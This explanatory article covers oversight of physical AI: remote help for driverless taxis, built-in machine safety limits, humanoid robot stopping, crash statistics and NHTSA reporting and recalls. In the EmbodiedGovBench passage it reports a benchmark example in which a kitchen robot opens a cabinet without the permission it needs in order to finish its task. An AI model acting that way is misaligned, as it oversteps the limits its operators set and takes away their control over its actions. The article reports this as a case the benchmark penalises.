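Suppose a storm floods an underpass. A driverless taxi stops at the edge of the water and sends a request for help. Another taxi will reach the underpass in six minutes, and its software may misclassify the water as a wet road.

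| Step | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A remote assistant looks at the images and realises that the road is flooded | 1 minute |
| Notice | The assistant alerts the duty manager, who confirms receipt | 30 seconds |
| Decision | The duty manager closes the underpass to the fleet | 1 minute |
| Action | Every taxi receives the change and takes another route | 30 seconds |

The total is three minutes, so the company has three to spare. But if the duty manager needs permission from a director who is in a meeting and calls back after ten minutes, the second taxi will be in the water before anyone decides. Faster software would barely help. The company can fix this by giving the duty manager authority to stop the taxis, and by closing the underpass automatically if nobody confirms the alert within a minute. Afterwards, someone still has to check that the stop or closure worked,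 find out why the software needed intervention, and decide when to reopen the road.

Even when people have plenty of time to intervene, the process can fail if one step never happens. At Kenwood High School, for example, news of the cancelled alert never reached the principal.

On the road the margins are far smaller. A remote worker who sees a child through the cameras of a car going 30 mph would need about 70 metres to stop it, if understanding the scene and deciding to brake took three seconds. The images take 0.25 seconds to arrive, based on Waymo's median one-way delay to its staff in the Philippines, so the car, moving at 13.4 metres per second, travels about 44 metres (13.4 × 3.25) before the worker sends a command. It travels another 3 metres before the command arrives and 22 more while braking at 4 metres per second squared. On-board software that reacts in half a second can stop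 the car in 29 metres. Even a remote worker who decided in one second would need about 43 metres.

Markey's office emphasises the connection delay and criticises Waymo because the delay is longer for its overseas staff than for its American staff, who are at 150 milliseconds. At 30 mph, a car travels 1.3 metres in the extra time, compared with 40 metres in the three seconds a person spends thinking. A remote person in Arizona would therefore be nearly as useless for preventing a collision as one in Manila. Delay does matter a great deal when someone is steering a car remotely, and the report cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make this dangerous.

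The companies mostly agree, and design their systems accordingly. Waymo says its requests for help aren't meant for avoiding collisions in real time. Aurora requires its trucks to stay safe if nobody answers, for example by pulling off the freeway. Once a vehicle has stopped somewhere safe, harm may be many minutes away instead of a second or two, and a person can pass the test easily.

However, a stopped car is not always safe. If it stops in a lane of a fast road, another vehicle may hit it. Waymo has a tool that lets specially trained staff prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph, although by February 2026 it had used the tool only in training. Tesla lets remote staff take direct control as a last resort, at up to 10 mph. These limits make sense given the calculation above, because in 3.25 seconds a car travels about 15 metres at 10 mph and only 3 metres at 2 mph.

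### When every car asks at once

A vehicle can get an answer in seconds only if a remote assistant is free. The average number of assistants busy at any moment is the number of vehicles, times the requests each makes per hour, times the seconds each request takes, divided by 3,600.

If 1,000 vehicles each ask for help once an hour, and each request takes 30 seconds, they create 30,000 seconds of work per hour, enough to occupy about eight people. The company needs more than eight on duty because requests bunch together. If they arrive at random, more than twelve will be open at once about 8% of the time.

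Then the power fails across the city and the traffic lights go dark. Each vehicle requests help every five minutes, and each request takes two minutes to handle because the junctions are confusing. Keeping up with the same 1,000 vehicles would now take 400 people. Twelve people can handle only 360 such requests an hour, so a typical car would wait more than two and a half hours for each answer. Waymo faced such a surge during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025.

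Outsiders don't have the data to calculate whether a real fleet has enough remote staff. Waymo (2026) reported about 70 remote staff on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. If all the vehicles were on the road and all the staff were constantly busy, each vehicle could have 84 seconds of help per hour. Whether that is enough depends on how often the vehicles need help, which all seven companies refused to tell Markey. Waymo called the figure a trade secret, but said that it tracks requests by city and time of day to plan its staffing. At the same ratio of staff to vehicles, the 20,000 cars that it reportedly wants by the end of 2027 would need about 470 people on duty. Waymo expects to need fewer people per car, because its cars request help less often per mile as the software improves. That may well be true on an ordinary day, but a company also needs enough staff, or some other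 plan, for a blackout.

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, has such a plan. It told Markey that it monitors in real time how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, calls in more people, moves work to another centre or makes fewer robotaxis available. Making fewer robotaxis available means fewer rides, possibly just when a storm or a blackout has sent people looking for a taxi. It also does little for the cars already in traffic, which must be able to reach a safe place and stop there without waiting for remote staff to respond.

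## The case for limits built into the machine

Engineers who specialise in machine safety want every physical AI system to be able to stop without waiting for a person. A supervisor deciding whether to stop a robot has to weigh late orders, the last false alarm and what the manager will say. A laser scanner that halts the robot when someone comes near works the same way on the busiest day as on a quiet one. People can still remove the scanner or change its settings, but they have to do so deliberately, often with a tool or a password, and that takes more effort than telling a supervisor to keep going.

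### Why instructions rank low

Safety engineers rank protective measures in a "hierarchy of controls." In a warehouse where robots cross a walkway, the best measure is to eliminate the hazard by moving the walkway so that people and robots never meet. The next best is to substitute lighter, slower robots. If people must still cross, engineers add a device such as a gate or a scanner. Instructions, such as a "look both ways" sign, rank below that, and protective equipment, such as steel-capped boots, ranks last.

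Instructions rank low because they work only if everyone follows them every time. If 50 workers each cross the robots' path 20 times a shift and obey the "look first" sign on 99.9% of crossings, someone will step out without looking once per shift on average. Training helps less than one might hope. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) describes an American worker who crossed a safety rail to clean up scrap metal in 1984, three weeks after finishing a one-week robotics course. The back end of the robot, which he had apparently thought was safe, crushed him.

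### Devices that limit a robot

*Physical human-robot interaction I* (Hoffmann, 2024), a university lecture in Prague, lists four ways for people and robots to work together. In a monitored stop, the robot stands still while a person is in its area, and a safety circuit checks that it stays still. In hand-guiding, a person leads the robot by the arm. Speed and separation monitoring slows the robot as someone approaches and stops it before they touch. Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps it gentle. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, set the limit for a steady squeeze at 140 newtons on the chest and 65 newtons (roughly the weight of 6.6 kilograms) on the face.

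Developers can also enforce operating limits in software. A manual may prohibit running a driverless taxi in thick fog, but a dispatcher with passengers waiting can decide that the fog isn't thick enough for the rule to apply. If the developer builds in the limit, the taxi stops accepting new trips when its sensors measure visibility below a set distance.

A separate safety controller often enforces these limits. The robot's learned model, which is far too large to check line by line, proposes a movement. The controller runs a short program with a few fixed rules, such as braking if the speed is too high or a person is too close. Engineers can test every rule, and the controller overrules the model regardless of the model's confidence. *Built for the Real World*, by the American humanoid robot maker Agility Robotics, describes how the company put such a controller inside its robot Digit to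 step in when the main software has a bug or makes a bad decision.

### How far away is far enough

For speed and separation monitoring, engineers have to work out how close a person may come before the robot must start to brake. They add up these distances:

separation distance = person's walk until the robot has stopped + robot's travel while it reacts + robot's travel while it brakes + allowance for reach + measurement error

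Suppose a robot takes 0.2 seconds to react and then slows by 2.5 metres per second every second. These two figures are invented but realistic. Engineers usually assume that a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second.

| Part of the distance | Robot moving at 1 m/s | Robot moving at 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Person's walk until the robot has stopped | 0.96 m | 0.64 m |
| Robot's travel while it reacts | 0.20 m | 0.10 m |
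| Robot's travel while it brakes | 0.20 m | 0.05 m |
| Allowance for an arm that reaches in before the sensor detects it | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Possible error in the two measured positions | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| Total | 1.71 m | 1.14 m |

More than half of the total is the distance the person walks, so a company that wants its robots to work closer to people must make them stop sooner, by improving their brakes or lowering their speed. The total also depends on how people move under pressure. A worker who runs at 3 metres per second to meet a picking target needs 2.55 metres, and a robot set for 1.71 metres may still be moving when the worker reaches it.

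### What the robot standards cover

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised ISO 10218, its main standard for industrial robots, in 2025. One part is for manufacturers and the other is for companies that install robots. ISO (2025) describes the manufacturers' part as covering inherently safe design, measures to reduce the remaining risk, and information for users, which is the order of the hierarchy of controls. The revision states more explicitly how reliable each safety function must be, incorporates the rules on close human contact from ISO/TS 15066, and adds cybersecurity where an intruder could make a robot dangerous. It also uses the term "collaborative applications" instead of "collaborative robots", because even an arm that moves gently is dangerous if it is holding a knife.

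ISO 10218 suits robot arms bolted to the floor. Prather and Keller (2025), in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, a report by a study group of the engineers' association IEEE, point out that most robot standards are written for machines that stay upright without actively balancing. ISO is therefore writing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that must balance. Novanta, whose staff help write the standard, reports in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would put publication around mid-2028. A committee draft was under review in June 2026. It covers only workplaces that keep the public out, and a second part on fitting these robots into a particular site will follow.

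These standards are voluntary unless a law or a contract makes them binding. China is considering mandatory national standards, including ones on the mechanical and electrical safety of humanoid robots. Its industry ministry opened a consultation this month on whether to draft them, according to Zhou and Zhang's report for the news agency Xinhua, *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (2026).

### Why a humanoid can't just switch off

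When a factory arm loses power, its brakes lock and hold it in place, but a walking humanoid falls over. Nathan Bivans, chief technology officer of FORT Robotics, which sells robot safety systems, argues in Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* that the fall can be worse than the danger that prompted the stop. The average humanoid weighs 66 kilograms, according to Prather and Keller, and can trap a small child under it.

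A category 0 stop cuts a robot's power immediately, while a category 1 stop keeps the motors powered until the robot has come to rest. Agility learned the difference in practice with its robot Digit, which first had a remote emergency stop and then a safety controller outside the robot. When Digit lost contact with that controller, it fell. The company then moved the controller on board and added a category 1 stop, which also works when the connection drops. Other makers may have been further behind. Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* reports that Melonee Wise, then Agility's chief product officer, complained at a trade show that humanoids lacked even a basic red stop button.

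A robot that might fall also needs a larger separation distance. Automate's *POSITRON Whitepaper*, a vendor's document, adds a term for the area that a falling robot would sweep. The average humanoid is 1.63 metres tall, so if it can land at full length, the separation distance in the example grows from 1.71 metres to 3.34. Few warehouse aisles have that much room, which is one reason to want a robot that can sit down when someone approaches.

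Even a category 1 stop may fail if the robot has one foot in the air and a heavy box in its arms. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) notes that humanoids usually carry out one fixed stopping manoeuvre, whether or not it can succeed from their current posture. The researchers instead trained one model to stop the robot and others to estimate whether a safe stop is possible. If it isn't, the robot switches to a damping mode, which resists the movement of its joints. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) proposes using such an estimate earlier, to intervene before the robot reaches a posture from which it cannot stop safely. Both ideas are sensible, but they put a learned model inside the emergency stop, and much of the appeal of a built-in limit was that engineers could check it completely.

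### A humanoid without a fence

Agility unveiled Digit 5 on 15 September 2026 as a humanoid that can work near people without barriers. The company calls this cooperative safety, meaning that the robot and people share a space at a safe distance. *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that Digit 5 uses AI and new sensors to detect people, and stops or sits down if necessary to avoid a collision. It also gives visual and audible signals before it moves. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) describes two further layers from FORT Robotics, a pendant that lets a person stop the robot and sensing that extends beyond the robot's own.

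There is little evidence so far that all this works. Agility says its robots have logged more than 65,000 hours of operation, but the earlier models worked behind barriers, so those hours are weak evidence of how Digit 5 will behave when a worker walks past. Even if Digit seriously injured no one in that time, we could rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about three serious injuries per 65,000 hours, or one per 21,700. At that rate, 500 robots each working 4,000 hours a year would cause about 92 serious injuries a year. The real rate is probably much lower, but 65,000 hours are too few to establish that.

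Engineers normally rely on analysis and certification to fill this gap. An earlier Digit had a safety controller designed to performance level d, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*. At that level, a safety function should fail dangerously less than once in a million hours. Proving this by experience alone would take about three million hours without a failure, so engineers calculate the failure rate from the reliability of the parts. But this calculation doesn't cover cases where a camera system's hardware works and its software fails to recognise a person kneeling behind a crate.

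NVIDIA announced in June that it and Agility would check Digit 5's safety software and AI components against several standards before final certification by a third party. Neither company had published a certificate for the robot by early December. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026) described Digit 5 in November as still in development, and Agility plans to ship it in 2027, about a year before ISO 25785-1 is due. Agility has about $300 million in orders and made an operating loss of $140 million in 2025, so it has strong reasons to keep to that date. In its favour, it has so far kept every robot it deployed behind barriers, although its customers would have preferred no barriers.

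### Limits at the moment of action

The working paper *When AI Acts on Matter* (2026) makes the general case against relying on documents and audits. Because physical harm is often too fast for people to prevent and impossible to undo, the paper calls it a category error to govern physical AI with tools meant for errors that people can correct afterwards. It proposes fixed limits that work at machine speed and block or weaken an action whenever conditions are outside set bounds.

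This is right about timing, but the documents matter more than it suggests, because somebody has to choose 1.71 metres and write down the assumption that people walk and don't run. If that assumption is wrong, the controller will consistently enforce the wrong distance.

Steve Yates, an engineer, argues in NSPE's *The Engineer's Duty in the Age of Industrial AI* (2026) that authority over a machine should be built into the machine, as it has been for decades in chemical plants, where a local controller closes a valve without approval from a central computer. Yates describes a 2023 accident at the Goonyella Riverside coal mine in Australia, where driverless trucks lost contact with their central systems and an excavator operator left his cab during the outage. As he was returning, the link came back, and a truck started up, reversed and hit the excavator. Nobody was hurt. A local rule that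 kept the truck still until someone confirmed the area was clear could have prevented the collision.

Bivans proposes almost the opposite for some decisions. In his design, a robot checks in with a site-wide controller that slows it down in crowded zones, and it rarely stops completely. That could make people less tempted to switch off an overcautious safety system. But the two proposals are compatible only if the robot becomes more careful when it loses the connection, for instance by running at its lowest speed.

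Researchers have begun to test whether such limits hold. *AEROS* (2026) describes a robot system that checks each requested skill against written permissions, such as a ban on using a knife. In 1,800 checks, it blocked every forbidden request and allowed every permitted one. The researchers point out that this follows from the rules themselves, so the test shows only that they programmed the rules correctly. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) sets out a harder test of whether the robot stops when a permitted action becomes dangerous halfway through. A person enters the workspace or the force rises too high during a task, and the researchers measure how often the robot carries on.

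*EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a wider benchmark from the same research programme as *AEROS*. In its worked example, a kitchen robot has to fetch a mug that is not where it should be. One robot opens a cabinet without the permission it needs, finds the mug and finishes the task. Another asks a supervisor first, waits 1.2 seconds for approval and also finishes. An ordinary benchmark would rate them equally, but this one gives the first robot 0.58 out of 1 for staying within its permissions and the second a full mark. The 0.58 is an average, and it seems generous for a robot that broke the only rule it faced. Qin and colleagues themselves warn against letting averages hide violations.

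### When the safety layer makes the same mistake

A safety controller can brake for a person only if a sensor detects them. Stanford Law School gives the example of a pallet that blocks a robot's camera. If the learned model and the safety layer both use that camera, the safety layer will repeat the model's mistake.

Suppose the model and the safety layer each miss a person in 1 of every 1,000 encounters. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same person once in a million encounters. But if one in ten misses has a cause that affects both, like the pallet, they will fail together about once in 10,000 encounters, a hundred times as often.

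Developers can add a different kind of sensor, such as a laser scanner or a camera on the ceiling. They can also make the robot slow down whenever something blocks its view, though this causes more delays. Some limits don't depend on detecting anyone. If a robot's motors can't move it faster than half a metre per second, it stays within that limit even when its cameras miss someone.

An automatic response can itself cause harm. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed in the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software failed to detect that she was underneath, and the taxi then pulled over to the kerb, dragging her more than 20 feet. Pulling over is sensible after most collisions, but here the taxi should have stayed where it was.

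### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine that Atomic Energy of Canada Limited sold in the 1980s. It treated patients with either a weak electron beam or X-rays, which it produced by firing a far stronger electron beam at a metal target. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had hardware interlocks, which are circuits and mechanical locks that kept the strong beam off unless everything was in position. The company left most of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software for the same checks.

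In March 1986 an operator of a Therac-25 radiation therapy machine in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays by mistake and quickly corrected it to "e" for electrons. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software missed corrections made in that time. The patient received an estimated 16,500 to 25,000 rads instead of 180. The screen showed only "Malfunction 54". Operators were used to such messages, so the operator pressed the key to proceed, and the machine fired again. Between 1985 and 1987 Therac-25 machines gave massive overdoses to six people, at least three of whom died.

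In a 1993 investigation of the accidents, Leveson and Clark Turner report that the Therac-20's software contained the same error. On that machine, the error had only blown fuses, because the hardware kept the beam off. The older model's good record had made the software look more reliable than it was. Digit's hours behind barriers could mislead in the same way, because a barrier prevents injury even when the robot fails to detect a worker. The manufacturer eventually added independent hardware shutdowns to the Therac-25.

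### Workers who go round the guard

A built-in limit protects people only if no one bypasses or removes it. In 1981 Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker in Japan, went to repair a robot behind a fence. Unhooking the fence would have cut the robot's power, but according to Posch, he climbed over it, accidentally switched the robot on, and died. Managers and engineers also remove protections. Uber had disabled the emergency braking in the test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018.

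People often bypass safety devices. A 2006 report by the German accident insurers' federation, HVBG, estimated that people had permanently or temporarily bypassed about 37% of the protective devices on metalworking machines. The figure is 20 years old and comes from a survey of one industry in one country, so it may not apply to a modern robot warehouse, but it is far too high to blame on a few reckless workers.

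Many safety engineers think bypassing is usually a sign of a badly designed task, whereas Posch attributes it to human nature. Workers tend to defeat guards when they set up a machine, clean it or clear a jam, because they often need to see it move and the guard stops it whenever they get close enough to look. If clearing a jam properly takes ten minutes and reaching round the guard takes one, a daily target will push people towards the shortcut. The designer can prevent the jams, or add a mode in which the machine moves slowly and only while the worker holds down a switch. ISO 14119, the standard for interlocks on guards, includes a method for assessing how strongly each task will tempt people to defeat the interlocks.

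This reply is persuasive for jobs that workers do every day. It is weaker for rare faults, which designers may not foresee, and for cases where a manager simply wants fewer stops. A bypassed guard also tends to look normal from the control room, because a taped-down gate switch gives the same signal as a closed gate. The company has to look for bypasses, for example by checking any gate that has apparently stayed shut all week on a machine that workers clean every day.

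## The case for monitoring in use and fast correction

Many operators, and some regulators, think people learn most about a physical AI system's dangers once it is in use, because tests and built-in limits cover only the hazards that somebody foresaw. Driverless taxis meet unforeseen situations every day. Their cameras record what happened, and the developer can correct the whole fleet within weeks, whereas a human driver who learns from a near miss improves only their own driving.

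Supporters of this view also argue that delay leads to avoidable deaths if the machine is safer than people. When its taxis were driving just over 4 million miles a week, Waymo estimated that they prevented about one serious-injury crash every eight days. At that rate, a regulator who kept a second fleet of the same size off the road for a year would allow about 45 serious-injury crashes that the second fleet would have prevented. The calculation assumes that the second fleet would be as safe in new places as the first, and that its rides would replace human driving instead of adding traffic. Jonathan Adkins, who heads GHSA, an association of American state road safety offices, complains in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the human record.

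### Why testing can't settle rare harms

The argument about delay depends on the taxis being safer, and a developer can hardly show that before release, because the worst harms are so rare. Suppose a fleet has driven n miles without a death. If the true rate is r deaths per mile, the chance of seeing none is e^(−rn). This falls to 5% when rn is about 3, which gives a simple rule:

95% upper bound on the rate = 3 / n

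In 2016 researchers at RAND, an American research institute, applied this reasoning to road deaths. Road crashes in America killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven, so a driverless fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by 0.0000000109) to show with 95% confidence that it was no worse. That would take a hundred test cars twelve and a half years, driving day and night at 25 mph. If one person died, the target would rise to about 435 million miles. The target also depends on the human death rate, which changes. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a rate of about 1.34 for 2022, which would lower the target without a death to 224 million miles.

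Developers can simulate far more miles than that, but a simulation contains only behaviour that someone programmed or recorded. If they change the software partway through, nobody knows how many of the earlier miles still count as evidence. A developer can therefore get this evidence only by running a large fleet in public, which is what the evidence was supposed to justify. Supporters of monitoring answer that the developer should start with a small fleet, track minor harms, which happen more often, and expand as the record improves.

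### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, close to the distance RAND calculated. Waymo's comparison with human drivers still doesn't settle whether its taxis are involved in fewer deaths per mile, because it counts deaths and serious injuries together.

To compare its taxis with human drivers, Waymo counts the crashes it must report to the federal government, whoever was at fault. For human drivers, it uses police crash records and mileage estimates from the same areas, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most. It also raises the human figure for injury crashes to account for the estimated 32% that people don't report to the police. The counts in the first three rows below are calculated from Waymo's rounded percentages and differences.

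| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers over the same distance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or serious injury | 3 | 58 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% fewer |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% fewer |
| Injured pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% fewer |

Three crashes is a small number, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The 95% confidence interval runs up to about nine, which would still be 85% fewer than expected. A few missing cases would matter more than chance. Waymo relies on police reports to classify serious injuries, and it marks a crash as "unknown" when it cannot get a report in time.

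Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) reached a similar result by a different method in *Rise of the machines*, an outside study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. They read descriptions of 736 crashes involving driverless and supervised vehicles and judged 78% too minor for a reasonable person to have reported to the police. That left Waymo's driverless cars with 64 crashes between 2021 and 2024, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers. These judgements were subjective, though the researchers counted doubtful cases against the driverless cars.

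### Which human drivers?

Critics mostly accept Waymo's crash counts but dispute the human baseline. For instance, the baseline is raised to account for a national estimate that 32% of injuries go unreported, and nobody knows whether that estimate fits Waymo's cities. Without this correction, the human injury rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would be 74% lower than the human rate instead of 82%.

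The choice of area matters more. In Waymo's figures, San Francisco is the best of five cities, with 90% fewer injury crashes. But Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that the IIHS study found 35% fewer crashes there and 76% fewer in Phoenix. In Austin, where the sample was small, the taxis crashed slightly more often than humans. The two studies count different things, and Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the San Francisco result. Teoh and colleagues also compared the taxis with drivers across the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo's baseline gave more weight to dense districts, where people crash more often. Waymo's own injury rate varies little between cities, from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles, but its human benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco.

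Another objection is that a company should do better than average drivers, who include drunk, distracted and aggressive ones. Nobody has good data on how many miles sober, attentive people drive, but even if excluding the worst drivers cut the expected number of serious crashes by a third, from 58 to 39, Waymo's three would still be far lower. The gap also remains when people drive newer cars. A study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, summarised in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), found 92% fewer injury claims against Waymo than against drivers in general, and 90% fewer than against people in the latest cars.

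Some of Waymo's advantage comes from having fewer people to hurt, since 31 of its 64 cars in the IIHS study had nobody inside. This benefits the public if the taxi replaces a private car, but it is weak evidence of how well the software drives.

Together, these criticisms change the size of Waymo's advantage but probably do not reverse it. The evidence covers only Waymo, on ordinary streets in a few cities without much snow. It excludes freeways, where Waymo has had some of its worst problems this year. Most other companies do not publish their mileage. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said the cars are safer "on a limited scale".

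### One collision, two readings

At about 8:30 on the morning of 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo taxi hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the taxi had just dropped off a passenger at the school and turned into a side street, where five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and hurried across the road through the gap in front of it. The taxi, travelling at 17 mph, braked but struck her near its right headlight. She had minor injuries and walked to the kerb, and a remote assistant in Michigan called 911.

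Defenders of the taxi can point out that it was well below the 25 mph limit and that the girl came out from between two vehicles. Local police said she had crossed away from the crosswalk and the crossing guard. If the taxi reacted in half a second and braked at 4 metres per second squared, it needed about 11 metres to stop. A human driver who took 1.5 seconds to react would have needed nearly 19 metres, and might well have hit her harder. The case also adds only one minor injury to a safety record far better than that of human drivers.

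People who blame the taxi can answer that a careful driver would not go 17 mph past a line of parents dropping off children. At 10 mph, the taxi could have stopped in less than 5 metres. A 15 mph zone had ended only about 40 feet before the impact. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, is investigating whether the taxi was cautious enough for a school at drop-off time, according to Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*. About 3,000 cars had the same driving system, so if one drives too fast past a school queue, the others probably do too, whereas one parent's carelessness is little evidence of how other parents behave.

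Both sides may be right, because they are answering different questions. Crash rates show whether replacing human drivers reduces injuries, while a single collision can reveal a software fault worth fixing. Adkins, quoted in Smart Cities Dive, wants people to judge the technology on millions of miles of driving rather than one viral video. That is good advice for deciding whether to keep the fleet on the road, but a company can decide that its cars should slow down beside a school queue without waiting for that much data.

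### What to watch

An operator who waits for injuries learns late and at someone else's expense. It can also monitor events that usually come before injuries.

| What to count | Example in a taxi fleet | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Harms | A taxi breaks a cyclist's arm | Serious ones are rare, and the count comes too late for the victim |
| Near misses | A taxi stops within half a metre of a pedestrian | The company decides what counts as near |
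| Breaches of operating limits | A taxi carries on in fog thicker than its approval allows | The software may not recognise the fog |
| Human interventions | A remote assistant overrules the taxi's plan | The count also falls when staff are too busy to intervene |
| Failed assumptions in the safety case | The school district buys white minibuses | Nobody may tell the company |

The company should divide most of these counts by miles driven, since a growing fleet will have more incidents even if it is getting safer. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) found that the number of driverless car incidents rose very slightly over time while the rate per million miles fell, although neither trend was statistically distinguishable from no change. The company should act on a failed assumption after a single case, such as one white minibus, whatever the rate.

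Safety engineers call near misses and similar events leading indicators, and injuries lagging indicators. Suppose a fleet has 50 near misses a month and one injury for every 1,000 near misses. It will injure someone about once every 20 months. If a bad software update triples the danger, near misses will rise to about 150 in the first month, a clear jump on a chart. Injuries will rise to about one every seven months, so there is a 41% chance that nobody will be hurt in the first six months.

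An early indicator is useful only while it rises and falls with injuries. Developers can reduce the number of hard stops by making the cars brake more gently, but this would improve the indicator while putting pedestrians in more danger. A company therefore still needs to count injuries, partly to check that its early indicators predict them.

### Setting the alarm

The company also has to decide in advance how many incidents in a month will lead it to act. Suppose a fleet averages two incidents a month. Because incidents happen at random, some months will have four or five even if nothing has changed. The table uses the Poisson distribution, which gives the chance of each monthly count when incidents are independent and happen at a steady average rate.

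| The company acts at | False alarm, if the rate is still 2 a month | Chance of an alarm in any month, if the rate has tripled to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 incidents | about once in 7 months | 85% |
| 5 incidents | about once in 19 months | 71% |
| 6 incidents | about once in 60 months | 55% |
| 8 incidents | about once in 76 years | 26% |

If the company acts at six incidents a month, it will have only one false alarm in five years, but it will miss a tripled rate in 45% of months. It has a 20% chance of missing it two months in a row, in which case a fleet with the fault will have had about four more incidents than usual over those two months, on average.

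Acting at four catches the fault sooner, but the company will interrupt a service that has no fault almost twice a year, and staff may start to assume that every alarm is false. The right threshold depends on how bad the incidents are and how much the response costs. The company can wait for six if the incidents are scraped bumpers, but it should act at four or even at one if cars are nearly hitting children. It can also use two thresholds, so that at four an engineer reads every incident report the same day, and at six the company stops the service in the affected areas.

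Larger fleets make the choice easier. With ten times as many cars and 20 incidents in a normal month, the company could act at 31 incidents, have a false alarm about once every six years, and catch a tripled rate virtually every time. But many more people are exposed to the fault while the company collects its data. Counting near misses is a safer way to get large numbers.

The threshold also has to rise as the fleet grows. If the number of miles doubles, four incidents a month become normal, and an alarm set at six will go off falsely about every five months. Managers will then have a good reason to raise it. But they might also raise it when the incident rate itself has gone up, much as NASA's managers accepted deeper and deeper burns. A company can guard against this by writing down the formula for the threshold, in incidents per million miles, before it sees the results.

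### What companies must report

NHTSA collects crash reports under its Standing General Order, first issued in 2021. The order applies only to companies that NHTSA names, and there were 106 of them as of May 2026. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect in June 2025 and runs until April 2028. It covers crashes on public roads in which the automated driving system was on at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand.

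A company must report a crash within five days of hearing about it if someone died or went to hospital, if any vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist, if an airbag opened, or if a vehicle needed towing. For lesser crashes, it has until the 15th of the following month. These include crashes with more than $1,000 of likely damage, and those with less damage if the driverless car hit something or was the only vehicle involved. The company must report an alleged crash even if it has not verified it. It can be fined up to $27,874 a day for a late or untruthful report, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

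The Order does not require companies to report near misses or mileage, and NHTSA rejected requests to add them in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). It said they would increase the burden on companies, and that the Order is meant to give early warning of defects, not to compare companies. NHTSA can still ask for mileage during an investigation. Its position on near misses is understandable, since companies would define them differently. Its position on mileage is harder to defend, because operators of driverless taxis know how far their cars have driven, and without that number nobody can tell whether a company with 50 crashes is more dangerous than one with five. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types across all the companies that report, but this does not measure how often they crash.

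Companies may also ask NHTSA to keep some details confidential, including the description of the crash and whether the car was within its operating limits. NHTSA plans to make the Order a permanent regulation. It is also working on tests of how driverless vehicles behave and hopes to finish them before President Trump's term ends, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

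### Recalls without a garage

When a manufacturer or NHTSA decides that a vehicle has a safety defect, the manufacturer must recall it. For driverless taxis, this usually means that the company files a report and sends new software to its own cars, so the fix doesn't depend on notifying owners and waiting for them to act.

A Waymo recall from this summer shows the steps. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones* (2026) reports that an internal committee met in late April to review six cases in which taxis had driven past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones. By the committee's next meeting in May, Waymo had identified seven more, and it restricted freeway driving while engineers looked for the cause. Its Safety Board decided on a recall on 8 June, and Waymo told NHTSA four days later. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall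 Report 26E035* (2026), the company began updating the 3,871 recalled vehicles on 16 June and finished on 29 June.

A company can also reduce the danger before it has a repair. In another 2026 recall, over flooded roads with higher speed limits, Waymo first narrowed the operating limits to keep its taxis away from places and weather where they were likely to meet floodwater. Every affected car had this change by 20 April, while engineers were still working on the final remedy. Narrowing the limits means fewer rides, but a company can do it before anyone understands the fault.

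Fast correction works only if the correction is right, and it can take months of driving to find out. In November, days after California barred Waymo's taxis from its freeways, the company announced two more recalls, one for taxis that entered closed freeway lanes and kept driving, and the other for taxis that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. The recalls covered all 4,488 of Waymo's vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). NHTSA is investigating whether Waymo's earlier recall over school buses worked.

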